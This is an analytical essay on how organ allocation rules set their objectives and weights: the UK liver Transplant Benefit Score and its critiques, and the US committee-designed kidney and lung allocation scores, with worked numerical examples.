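*Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the official policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, explains how the objective changed. In November 2013 the agency set up a working group to compare ways of offering livers and recommend the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit.

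Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who developed the scheme, describe the statistics behind this choice in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They used national records to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would have received each liver under three rules, using patients whose records had not been used to build the models. One rule used only predicted survival on the list, another used only predicted survival after a transplant, and the third used the difference between the two predictions. The third rule came out best when they compared deaths on the list and total years lived.

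The simulation could identify a best rule only because the working group had already defined "best" in its instructions. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes that British policy measures an offering scheme's success by survival from registration rather than from the operation. If the count began at the operation, a scheme could improve its results by passing over the sickest patients, because their deaths on the waiting list would not be counted.

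The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, sets out the three candidate goals in a guide for patients:

- *Need* puts the sickest first. This keeps deaths on the list low and is easy to understand, but the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards.
- *Utility* puts first the people who will live longest after a transplant. It gets the most life from each liver, but more of the sickest patients die waiting.
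- *Benefit* looks for patients who would die soon without a transplant and do well with one. The charity calls it the hardest goal to check.

The guide also explains that time spent waiting doesn't count for most patients because research found that counting it did not help to achieve any of the three goals. That is a good reason for anyone who accepts those goals. But people who think that three years on a list give a patient a claim usually mean that taking turns is fair, not that waiting predicts survival, so no study of survival could show them to be wrong.

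### Queues and lotteries around the score

Some patients fall outside the single objective. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed come first, in order of registration among those with a compatible blood group. People who need several organs and patients with hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer, also come before the scored list. If a liver is suitable for splitting, the left part usually goes to a child or small adult before the rest goes to someone on the adult list.

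When a liver reaches the ordinary adult list, the software randomly selects which of two groups of patients will be offered it. It selects patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer 90 per cent of the time, and ranks them by score. The other 10 per cent of the time, it selects patients with "variant syndromes", such as an itch so severe that the patient can hardly sleep, and ranks them by waiting time. The odds reflect each group's share of registrations. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that, excluding the first wave of the pandemic, the draw sent 4,419 livers to the first group and 491 to the second, a ratio of nine to one.

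This applies to livers donated after brain death. When a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to the local centre, where doctors choose the recipient much as they did before.

The allocation system uses constraints, queues and a lottery alongside the score. People had to decide where the score would stop applying, and they gave patients with variant syndromes a protected share of livers because a survival score would not have served them well.

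### Two patients and a five-year limit

The current score uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests, kidney treatment and tumour size, and six about the donor, including age and cause of death. Because the score depends partly on the donor, the software calculates a new one for every patient each time a liver becomes available.

The five-year limit can matter more than any of these facts. Suppose that Nadia, who is 30, and Martin, who is 62, could both use the same liver:

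| | Nadia, 30 | Martin, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of surviving the operation | 90% | 90% |
| Further years if the operation succeeds | 40 | 15 |

Both would outlive the five-year limit if the operation succeeded, so each can expect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 years with the liver. Their capped scores are:

- Nadia: 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 years
- Martin: 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 years

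Martin gets the liver. Over a whole lifetime the order reverses:

- Nadia: (0.9 × 40) − 3 = 33 years
- Martin: (0.9 × 15) − 1 = 12.5 years

Extending the limit to ten years would not change the result, since Nadia would score 6 and Martin 8. She would overtake him only if the limit passed 17 years. In reality, some patients like Martin would die sooner than others, so the order would probably change earlier, but he might still be ahead with a few more years of records.

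One argument for choosing Martin is that both patients may live if another suitable liver arrives in two years, since he can have this one and Nadia can have the next. If Nadia goes first, Martin will probably be dead by then. Ranking patients by lifetime gain, one liver at a time, ignores that some of them can wait. But the argument depends on Nadia getting a later liver. If someone as sick as Martin joins the list before each new liver arrives, she will keep waiting until she is as close to death as they are.

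Public descriptions of the score define benefit in different ways. The official policy defines it as a difference in expected survival, which is the definition used in the example. The British Liver Trust's guide also describes it as a difference in the chance of being alive in five years. Under that definition Nadia and Martin would tie, because each has a 90 per cent chance with the liver and none without it. The formula's published results are in days, which fits the first definition.

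Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because they had only that much follow-up data. The limited data therefore helped determine how much weight the algorithm gave to a young person's future.

### The evidence on age

Attia and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in real patients, in a study that seven patient organisations cite in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They took the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who had attended Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. They combined these records with representative synthetic data and calculated what the scoring model would predict for different ages.

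| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two age groups were equally ill by the older formula, yet the older patients' median score was nearly twice as high. The difference comes almost entirely from the prediction of survival without a transplant. Most patients in both groups can expect to live for nearly all of the five years (about 1,826 days) after a transplant, so the prediction of survival with one barely affects the order. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need. If so, a rule meant to balance need against outcome is in practice close to sickest-first, and age helps determine who counts as sickest.

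Attia and colleagues found that some older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely before they were ill enough to qualify for the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which means highly urgent disease, for an offer to be likely. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were, in an interview quoted by Narayanan and colleagues. The modelling supports the claim that younger patients were severely disadvantaged, but not quite that they were completely excluded from priority.

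The study is also limited because its patients came from one unit and it calculated scores instead of following offers. The two predictions of survival without a transplant could be right, since an older body may fail sooner at the same level of liver disease. But Attia and colleagues suspect that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data make these predictions less accurate. They also report that death rates became equal across the age range after the scheme began, which suggests that the previous system had left some age groups, probably the older ones, at greater risk.

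### Cancer, hospital beds and other repairs

The score's treatment of cancer patients was harder to defend. Attia and others showed in *The Lancet* in 2023 that the model predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Since longer predicted survival without a transplant means a lower score, having cancer moved a patient down the list. For roughly the first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score.

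Narayanan and colleagues suggest the likely cause was that the developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using different groups of people. The cancer group may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look reasonable by itself, so the absurdity appeared only when researchers ran the same patient through both.

A commenter on the essay cited a published defence by Raj and colleagues, who argued that young cancer patients often have more stable livers and that their cancer may return if they have a transplant early. This could justify ranking some of them lower, but it doesn't explain why a tumour would make an otherwise identical patient live longer.

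The agency updated the models on 4 October 2022. The patient organisations welcomed the attempt to help cancer patients but were still asking in 2025 whether it had worked. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes a more thorough fix, a single benefit model for patients with and without the most common form of liver cancer, so that everyone is measured on the same scale.

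In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, the agency made another change to the models for people without cancer. It set the effect of already being in hospital to zero, although this factor was statistically significant. A factor can help to predict death and still be a poor basis for priority. Hospital admission, for example, depends partly on local doctors and on whether a bed is free.

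The system also had an ordinary software fault. In September 2019, an untested change affected how many named patients appeared when the system matched a liver, and the agency removed the change after eight days.

### Did fewer people die?

The scheme's developers, Allen and colleagues, reported that in its first two years deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients survived longer from the date of listing. Survival after the operation did not worsen.

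The agency's ninety-month review, dated October 2025, shows less even results. It counts patients who died on the list together with those whom doctors removed because their condition had deteriorated. The ranges below cover groups of patients who registered in different years.

| Died or left the list through deterioration | Before the scheme | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
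| Within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

At least one group did much better than any before 2018, but another did slightly worse in its first year. The share of patients who received a transplant within a year also varied, from 59 to 74 per cent. As in the developers' paper, survival after transplantation did not change significantly.

These accounts are compatible because they cover different periods and count different things. The developers reported on two years, while the later review also covers the pandemic, when the agency stopped offering livers to named patients from March to July 2020. Counting removals from the waiting list also matters, because a patient who becomes too ill for surgery has not been saved.

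Neither account can show how much of the improvement came from the score. In 2018 the United Kingdom also moved from regional offering to a national list, which by itself could have helped very sick patients in badly served areas. A fair test would have compared the score with UKELD on the same national list. The evidence supports the view that the new scheme as a whole reduced deaths at first, but it gives less reason to think that this objective was responsible.

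### What patients warned of and asked for

A patient group had objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In comments that Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group said that the limit underestimated the years of life a young adult stood to gain. It also said that long waits did particular harm to the careers and families of young people, who had "not yet had the chance to live their lives".

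The first argument is that life-years are what matter but the score counts them badly. The second argument would hold even if the score counted life-years perfectly. It resembles the principle, described by Persad and colleagues, of favouring people who have had the fewest years so far.

By April 2025, patient organisations were asking for broader changes. In their joint response, they accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but asked the agency to review the weighting of age and put more emphasis on years gained beyond the five-year limit. They also wanted independent experts to check the calculation and the agency to explain it openly, because patients couldn't tell how much each factor counted.

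Their other main request was to include quality of life. One patient, who was 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and spent much of that time unable to work or do anything but sleep on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide. Such suffering affects a survival score only if it changes the patient's predicted date of death, so even an accurate prediction gives a low score to someone who is miserable but stable.

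The organisations admitted that comparing quality of life across different diseases would be difficult.

### What the review recommended

The agency was already reviewing the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement of 29 September 2025, responds to a draft of the review's report. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood. According to its statement, the draft recommended:

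- a score based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors that UKELD leaves out;
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable;
- clearer objectives for the scheme and a simpler, more flexible design;
- a single system that also covers cancer and variant syndromes, with extra points for certain diagnoses;
- a calculator that lets people work out a score;
- the immediate introduction of an appeals process.

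This would change the objective as well as the predictions. A score based on need would no longer subtract one survival time from another, and adding quality of life would require someone to decide how many points to give a year of sleeplessness relative to a given risk of death. People could then debate the weights that the single objective had hidden, as they can when American transplant committees set them in public.

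PSC Support backed the move to allocation by need, provided that the new score made proper allowance for other factors. It also worried about delay. According to the draft, some changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years. The charity wanted the new system to prove fair before local doctors gave up control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Those livers had given some of its members a way around the score.

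The reform moved slowly. In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported ongoing work to examine the effect of the recommendations. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, then announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method for elective patients. The agency does not seem to have replaced the score by then, although journal articles can lag behind practice.

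### Does computation favour utilitarian aims?

Narayanan and colleagues use the scheme to argue that automation in general favours utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that does the most good overall, because totals are easy to calculate and other moral claims are not. Many people feel that a patient born with liver disease has a stronger claim than one who drank heavily. Some donors might want their organs to help their own community. No committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking, and any number would provoke a fight. A formula that seems to come straight from the data lets everyone avoid that decision.

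They don't reject utilitarian rules outright. They want societies to adopt them through a democratic process, and not because they are convenient for computers.

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives some support to their account of how the change happens. Doctors have long considered outcomes important, but most countries ranked liver patients by urgency, partly because survival after a transplant was hard to predict. Better algorithms could make outcome-based allocation more practical. A value can therefore gain influence over policy because it has become easier to measure, even if no one has argued that it matters more.

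The reader who defended the score replied that the old rule was statistical too, which is a strong point against the claim that calculation itself favours utilitarianism. UKELD was a formula, and doctors used it to put the sickest patients first, which is not a utilitarian principle. A queue is even easier to automate, since the software only has to compare dates. The present scheme uses both a queue and a lottery.

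The score is also a poor example of utilitarianism. It leaves out Nadia's life after the first five years and whether a patient spends the wait in torment, both of which a utilitarian would care about. Its designers had five years of follow-up, and according to PSC Support the review found few validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting. The scheme seems biased towards what hospitals already record, which only sometimes matches what utilitarians value.

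Part of the criticism still stands. Blame, gratitude and lost youth are hard to find in hospital data. A committee might leave out a patient's drinking because it thinks doctors should not punish people, or because it could not agree on how much weight to give it. The formula would look the same in both cases, so the public can't tell a principled omission from an evasion unless the committee explains its reasons.

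A utilitarian has reason to want fewer deaths on the list, and so does someone who thinks that the people closest to death have the strongest claim. The working group received this aim as an explicit instruction in 2013, before anyone had built the score. People set the ranking, and the software only applies it. Critics can fairly say that a count of deaths treats the loss of a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old as equal, and that the public had little part in deciding that it should.

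### What better data can correct

Many complaints about the score combine a possible prediction error with a value judgment. Research can correct such an error but can't settle the value judgment.

| Complaint | What better data could show | What people would still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave cancer patients too long to live | How long they survive with and without a transplant | Whether survival should determine their place |
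| Young patients score too low | Whether they really survive three times as long without a transplant | Whether age may affect priority at all |
| The score stops at five years | How long people live after 10 or 20 years | How many future years should count |
| The score ignores suffering | How badly each disease affects daily life | How much relief should count against a risk of death |

The cancer anomaly is almost purely an error. No one involved had decided that a tumour should lower a patient's priority by appearing to prolong life, so correcting the model served everyone's aims.

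Age is more complicated. Narayanan and colleagues suggest three remedies: gather better data, require the results to match an age distribution that society considers fair, or remove age from the model. Only the first corrects the forecast. The second requires someone to choose the distribution. The third, which they like least, would make the predictions less informed so as to treat age as irrelevant. Suppose new records showed that Nadia had one year left without a transplant instead of three. Her capped score would rise to 3.5, the same as Martin's. The records would not show whether her 40 possible years should break the tie.

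The researchers who proposed the single model for patients with and without liver cancer make a similar distinction. Unlike the British Liver Trust, they are confident that doctors can accurately predict survival after a transplant, but they still say that people need to agree on whether benefit should affect allocation at all.

A recent change to British heart transplant rules is an example of such a decision. The old rules placed children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or older, and children were waiting five times as long. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that after pressure from doctors and families, the agency announced in December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority for those hearts. The waiting times showed that children were losing out, but the agency still had to decide that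 they should come first.

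## Kidneys and lungs in the United States: committees, public comment and weighted scores

American transplant rules cannot pursue a single objective as the British liver score does, because federal law requires them to serve several goals at once. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 set up the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which keeps the national waiting lists and writes the rules for ranking the people on them. A federal regulation called the Final Rule sets most of the goals. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for the network's board, list the main duties:

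- rank candidates from most to least urgent, using objective medical criteria;
- make the best use of donated organs, without wasting them or using them in futile transplants;
- promote patients' access to transplants and allow for the particular needs of children;
- place organs efficiently.

Where a patient lives may count only as far as these goals require.

The law assigns no weights to the goals. For each organ, a volunteer committee of transplant professionals and people from the patient community proposes how to balance the goals. The network then invites public comment, and its board votes on the proposal. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the process.

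### Ten years of argument over kidneys

Dialysis can keep people with kidney failure alive for years, so the network could rank kidney candidates mainly by waiting time. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how the network moved away from this approach in a redesign that began around 2004 and ended with a new system in December 2014.

The queue was easy to understand but matched kidneys to people badly. A kidney that could have worked for another 30 years might go to a 75-year-old who died with it still working. A 25-year-old might get an old kidney that soon failed, and then have to queue again.

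The kidney committee's first answer was a score called *life years from transplant*. It took the years a patient could expect to live with a new kidney and subtracted the years they could expect without one, counting a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year because of its poorer quality. Two invented patients show the effect:

- Irene, 35, can expect 30 years with a transplant or 15 on dialysis: 30 − (0.8 × 15) = 18.
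- Oscar, 65, can expect 12 years with a transplant or 5 on dialysis: 12 − (0.8 × 5) = 8.

The kidney score favoured younger patients because it counted survival over a whole lifetime, whereas the British liver score counts only the first five years, which favours older patients.

Older patients objected that they would lose their chance of a transplant, and people who had spent years on dialysis expected their turn to come. Critics doubted that the formula could predict one person's lifespan, and patients found it hard to work out their own priority.

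In 2011 the committee proposed a simpler system that would offer the best 20 per cent of kidneys to the 20 per cent of candidates with the longest expected survival, and the rest first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. The committee dropped age matching after federal officials objected that it conflicted with the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which restricts the use of age in programmes that receive federal money.

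The board approved a compromise in 2013. The best 20 per cent of kidneys go first to the 20 per cent of candidates with the longest expected survival, which the software estimates from age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. Waiting time decides who gets most of the rest. It now runs from the day dialysis began, even if doctors took years to list the patient, which helps people who reach a specialist late. Candidates whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys get extra points, and the number rises steeply for those hardest to match.

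Age therefore still counts, but only as one factor in a survival forecast. The compromise also meant that the committee did not have to decide how many years of waiting are worth one year of life, because expected survival governs one share of the kidneys and waiting time governs most of the others. The British scheme similarly sets aside a tenth of livers for patients with variant syndromes. The US committee still had to choose 20 per cent instead of 10 or 50, and that choice affects the balance between survival and waiting time much as a weight would.

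*Early Changes in Kidney Distribution under the New Allocation System* (2016), by Massie and colleagues, compared the first nine months of the new system with the previous two years. Transplant rates rose by 19 per cent for Black candidates, 13 per cent for Hispanic candidates and 47 per cent for people aged 18 to 40. They fell by 10 per cent for people over 70. Patients whose antibodies ruled out almost every donor rose from 1 to 10 per cent of recipients. Fewer kidneys went to people more than 30 years older than the donor. However, the share of kidneys that were slow to start working rose from 25 to 30 per cent. The network had largely got the redistribution it wanted, partly through a lower transplant rate for older patients, as they had feared.

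Waiting time also depended on a disputed formula. Candidates who are not yet on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls low enough. One common equation adjusted for race in a way that overestimated Black patients' kidney function, so their waiting time started late. In 2023 the network required hospitals to correct the dates. According to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026), 21,119 candidates had been credited with a median of 1.7 more years of waiting time by June 2025. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others.

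### From boxes to a single lung score

The lung committee started from a different system, which sorted the candidates for an adult donor's lungs into 36 groups by distance, age and blood type. The software went through the groups in order. Within most groups, it ranked people by the *lung allocation score*, which combined expected survival over the next year with and without a transplant and gave twice as much weight to survival without one.

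A candidate in a lower category could never rank above one in a higher category. The first boundary was 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) point out in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* that a candidate 251 nautical miles away with a score of 90, who was probably close to death, would rank below a candidate just inside the boundary with a score of 30.

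In 2018 the board decided to replace the boxes with *continuous distribution*, first for lungs and eventually for every organ. Under this approach, each candidate gets a *composite allocation score*:

score = (weight₁ × rating₁) + (weight₂ × rating₂) + …

Each rating measures the candidate on one attribute from 0 to 100, and the weights add up to 100 per cent. In an example from Miller and Alcorn, urgency has a weight of 25 per cent, so a candidate with an urgency rating of 75.608 earns 18.902 points for urgency.

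The ratings contain value judgements too. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line, so every extra day earns the same number. Points for urgency follow a curve, because losing a day matters more to someone with four days left than to someone with 100. In an informal committee poll on the urgency scale, five members wanted a shallow curve, four a steep one and nobody a straight line, according to minutes from the OPTN (2020). Staff offered to develop a curve between the two.

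### The weights in the old rules

The network also wanted to know what weights its old rules had implied. Nobody had chosen any, because the rules sorted patients into categories. Stewart and colleagues took 6,466 rankings that the software had produced for adult donors in 2018 and fitted the points formula that most closely reproduced them. Economists normally use this method, called revealed preference analysis, to infer what people value from their choices, but here the rankings came from a fixed set of rules.

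The fitted formula takes off 0.007 points for each nautical mile between the donor and the candidate's hospital, and adds 0.04 for each point of the lung allocation score. To compare attributes, Stewart and colleagues multiplied these rates by the widest range in the data:

| Attribute | Widest difference | Points at stake | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4,415 nautical miles | 30.9 | 81% |
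| Lung allocation score | 96 points | 3.8 | 10% |
| Blood type | identical or only compatible | 2.0 | 5% |
| Age | 12 and over, or younger | 1.6 | 4% |

The 81 per cent is less dramatic than it looks because it compares a candidate at the donor's own hospital with one 4,415 miles away, who would rarely have been a practical choice. If the widest distance were 1,000 miles, distance would be worth 7 points and its share would fall to 48 per cent under the same formula, so a percentage weight means little unless people also know the range it covers.

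The trade-off between a patient's score and distance is easier to interpret as an exchange rate. Under the old rules, 25 extra points on the lung allocation score offset about 143 nautical miles of extra distance from the donor hospital. A seriously ill patient could therefore lose a lung to a much healthier patient who was a short flight closer.

### Turning comparisons into weights

To find out what people wanted instead, the network used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed to turn simple comparisons into numerical weights. The following example has three attributes and one imaginary participant.

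In step one, the participant compares the attributes in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The participant rates urgency over survival after the transplant at 2, survival over short travel at 3, and urgency over short travel at 4.

The second step is to put the answers in a matrix. Each number shows how much more the item in its row matters than the item in its column, so the opposite comparison gets the reciprocal.

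| | Urgency | Survival | Short travel | Cube root of row's product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Short travel | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

*Step three* is to calculate the weights. Each attribute's weight is the cube root of the product of the numbers in its row, divided by the sum of all three cube roots, 3.58. It is a cube root because there are three attributes. Saaty's method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three attributes.

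*Step four* is to check the answers against each other. If urgency matters twice as much as survival, and survival three times as much as short travel, then urgency should matter six times as much as short travel, but the participant said four. The mismatch is measured by multiplying each number in the urgency row by the weight of its column and adding the products: (1 × 0.56) + (2 × 0.32) + (4 × 0.12) = 1.68. Dividing the total by urgency's own weight gives about 3.02 when the weights are not rounded. Perfectly consistent answers would give exactly 3.

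The consistency index is (3.02 − 3) ÷ 2, or 0.01. Random answers to three comparisons have an average index of 0.58, so the consistency ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.02. Saaty accepts ratios up to 0.1. If the participant had said that short travel was twice as important as urgency, the answers would have been circular, with a ratio of about 0.63.

This check can catch a muddle but not a bad judgement. Someone who consistently cared about almost nothing except short flights would pass.

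### What 196 people wanted

In 2020 the network invited patients, professionals and the public to compare six attributes of lung transplant candidates. Alcorn (2020) reports in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* that 196 people took part, spending an average of eight minutes each. Transplant hospital staff made up 44 per cent of participants, and patients, counted together with recipients' families, made up 31 per cent.

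The committee did the same exercise, discussed the results, and then did it again. The table compares the old policy with the community's answers, in which each of six groups counts equally, and with the committee's second set of answers.

| Attribute | Old policy | Community | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 29% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 13% |
| Age | 4% (for adults) | 22% (for children) | 31% (for children) |
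| Hard to match | 5% | 18% | 17% |
| Has donated an organ | – | 11% | 4% |
| Distance or efficient placement | 81% | 10% | 6% |

Both groups wanted distance to count for much less, although the caution about the 81 per cent still applies. They also ranked young children above adults for adult donors' lungs, reversing the old priority.

Groups within the community disagreed more than the averages suggest. Hospital staff were the only group to put urgency first. Staff at organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, gave top priority to candidates who had previously donated an organ. Every other group ranked prior donation last or second to last. When comparing only urgency and survival after a transplant, members of the general public gave survival 64 per cent of the weight, almost the reverse of the weighting in the old score.

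The committee's own answers changed after discussion. A tissue specialist explained that candidates whose antibodies ruled out 99.99 per cent of donors needed priority early, because there might be no lungs they could accept by the time their cases became urgent. In the second round, the weight the committee gave to hard-to-match patients rose from 10 to 17 per cent. The meeting minutes don't prove that this argument caused the change, but it gave members a reason to reconsider that they could not have got from eight minutes alone with an online form.

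Members also debated how much priority to give children. One was comfortable with a 50-year-old losing a lung to a 14-year-old, even if the older patient would live longer, because the 50-year-old had already had 50 years. Someone pointed out that only about half of recipients under 18 survive for five years. Thirteen members nevertheless put children ahead of urgency, one put urgency first and one considered them equal, according to the minutes of the October meeting (OPTN, 2020).

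### Two candidates and four sets of weights

The committee then drew up four sets of weights for a first round of simulations. Two were close to its survey answers, and two were deliberately more extreme. The weights can be tried on two invented adults who have never donated an organ. Rosa is hard to match and should do well after a transplant. Walter is sicker and closer to the donor, but his outlook after a transplant is worse.

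| Rating out of 100 | Urgency | Survival | Hard to match | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 40 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Walter | 80 | 30 | 10 | 90 |

The weights below add up to less than 100 because neither candidate can earn points for being a child or a past donor.

| Option | Urgency | Survival | Hard to match | Placement | Rosa | Walter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency counts double | 28 | 14 | 17 | 6 | 32.2 | **33.7** |
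| Urgency and survival equal | 21 | 21 | 17 | 6 | **35.0** | 30.2 |
| More for proximity | 14 | 14 | 11 | 40 | 41.2 | **52.5** |
| More for hard-to-match patients | 14 | 14 | 40 | 11 | **38.3** | 29.3 |
| Adopted in 2023 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 10 | **41.0** | 38.0 |

Walter wins under two of the four options and Rosa under the other two. Rosa gets the lungs under the weights that took effect on 9 March 2023. Of the remaining 25 points in the adopted score, 20 go to children and 5 to past donors.

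### Simulated deaths and nautical miles

The committee used simulations to see what different weights would do to a whole waiting list. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the network's data, ran two rounds. Miller and Alcorn give the results of the second, of which these are the clearest comparisons:

| Weight on placement | Urgency to survival | Waiting-list deaths | Recipients dead within two years | Median distance in nautical miles |
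|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| 10% | 1:1 | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| 20% | 1:1 | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
| 10% | 2:1 | 231 | 23.7% | 345 |
| 20% | 2:1 | 247 | 23.9% | 245 |

In simulations, all the new options greatly reduced deaths on the waiting list, but lungs had to travel further. The committee chose a 10 per cent weight for placement and equal weights for urgency and survival.

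Doubling the weight on urgency would have prevented another 29 simulated waiting-list deaths than equal weighting did. Equal weighting lowered the share of recipients who died within two years by only 0.3 percentage points, so its main advantage must come in later years. The committee had switched from one-year to five-year survival after analysts found they could predict both about equally well, and participants in the community exercise had complained that one year was too short.

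Committees usually picked weights and then looked at the results. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped reverse this process. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard on which users set targets and an algorithm finds the weights that best meet them. In one demonstration, the researchers asked for the fewest total deaths, a median distance of no more than 200 nautical miles and no loss for young children. The algorithm found weights that cut simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932.

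The team repeated this for many distance limits to trace a Pareto frontier between waiting-list deaths and distance. The curve bent at a placement weight of about 10 per cent. Below that weight, lungs travelled further but few additional lives were saved, and above it, journeys were shorter but deaths rose quickly. The committee asked for simulations at 10, 15 and 20 per cent (OPTN minutes, 2021), then chose 10.

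The bend was a good reason to look closely at 10 per cent, but the committee still had to choose. With equal weights on urgency and survival, going from 10 to 20 per cent cut the median journey by 117 miles and added 20 simulated deaths. Someone worried about the cost of flights and the strain on surgical teams could defend that trade, but not if they cared only about deaths.

The simulations also had limits. The dashboard relied on a model built from data on patients and organs between 2009 and 2011. The model assumed that hospitals would accept or decline offers much as they had before, although the new rules would send those offers to very different places.

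### Doubts about the exercise

The 196 participants were volunteers, and one committee member asked whether so few could represent the community. Staff replied that the exercise was not an opinion survey and that hearing from informed people mattered more than the number of participants. This is a reasonable defence of a consultation, and the committee did not simply copy the results. But its chair also noted that no group had supported the old two-to-one ratio and took this as a sign that giving survival more weight was the right direction, so a small sample of volunteers still helped to justify the change.

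Weighting each group equally stopped hospital staff from dominating the average, but it was also a choice about how much each group's opinions should count. Whoever assigns delegates in a moral parliament faces the same choice.

The wording of the questions may have mattered even more. The form defined survival as surviving one year after the transplant, which the chair thought was almost a given. Several members said they would have answered differently if asked about long-term survival. The questions also did not tell participants what effect their answers would have in practice. Staff converted the answers into exchange rates between expected survival on the waiting list and distance. One day less of expected survival was worth 47 nautical miles according to the committee's first answers, 27 according to the community's, and 1.2 under the old rules. One member found these figures unsettling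 and said they would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers.

Staff had considered using a discrete choice experiment instead, in which people choose between detailed cases, but thought it worked less well with patients. They also stressed that nobody had to adopt the survey's weights. Even so, a sensible answer to whether urgency matters more than efficiency depends on how much of each is at stake, as it would if the choice were between food and housing.

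An abstract preference for giving children priority can have a surprising result. At a weight of 31 per cent, a child 5,000 nautical miles away would outrank an otherwise similar adult in the donor's own hospital. The final weight of 20 per cent has the same effect, because placement is worth at most 10 points. The committee saw this effect before it chose the weight, but the people who filled in the form had not seen it when they answered.

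The scores also look more exact than they are. The software calculates them to four decimal places, although the weights are round numbers and nobody can predict survival to the day. A patient can therefore get the first offer by a ten-thousandth of a point. The software has to produce some order, and the extra decimals make ties rare. Ties go to the patient who has waited longer. The network could instead have drawn lots among patients with nearly equal scores, much as New York's ventilator guidelines do. Doctors who think a score misses something important about a patient can ask a review board for an exception, but not for the part of the score based on distance.

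### The dispute over distance

The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that early analyses found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Among candidates who needed lungs together with a heart, liver or kidney, Jiang and Alderete (2026) found better access to transplants, similar waiting-list mortality and similar results six months after surgery. Such comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of the score from other changes in transplant medicine over the same years.

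People with blood type O, who can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, soon began falling behind under the weighted scores, so the network gave them more points in September 2023. The committee had discussed this risk in 2020, when staff warned that a steep curve for hard-to-match patients would help those with rare antibodies but reduce the extra points for blood type, and members chose the steep curve.

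The biggest dispute has been about distance. According to HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the agency's preliminary analysis in October 2025 found that procurement organisations were increasingly skipping patients on the list, and that the rise coincided with the new lung policy. In November the network's board voted to move points from height, antibodies and blood type to placement efficiency. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* objects that the board did this without first inviting public comment and against the lung committee's unanimous advice.

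The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups wrote to HRSA and the network in February. They argued that the skipping of lung candidates had largely stopped by itself, and that modelling presented to the committee predicted more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among people who are hard to match. According to RT Magazine, a later modelling study found that the amendment affected nearly 24 per cent of the highest-priority candidates and that type O patients were among those who lost most.

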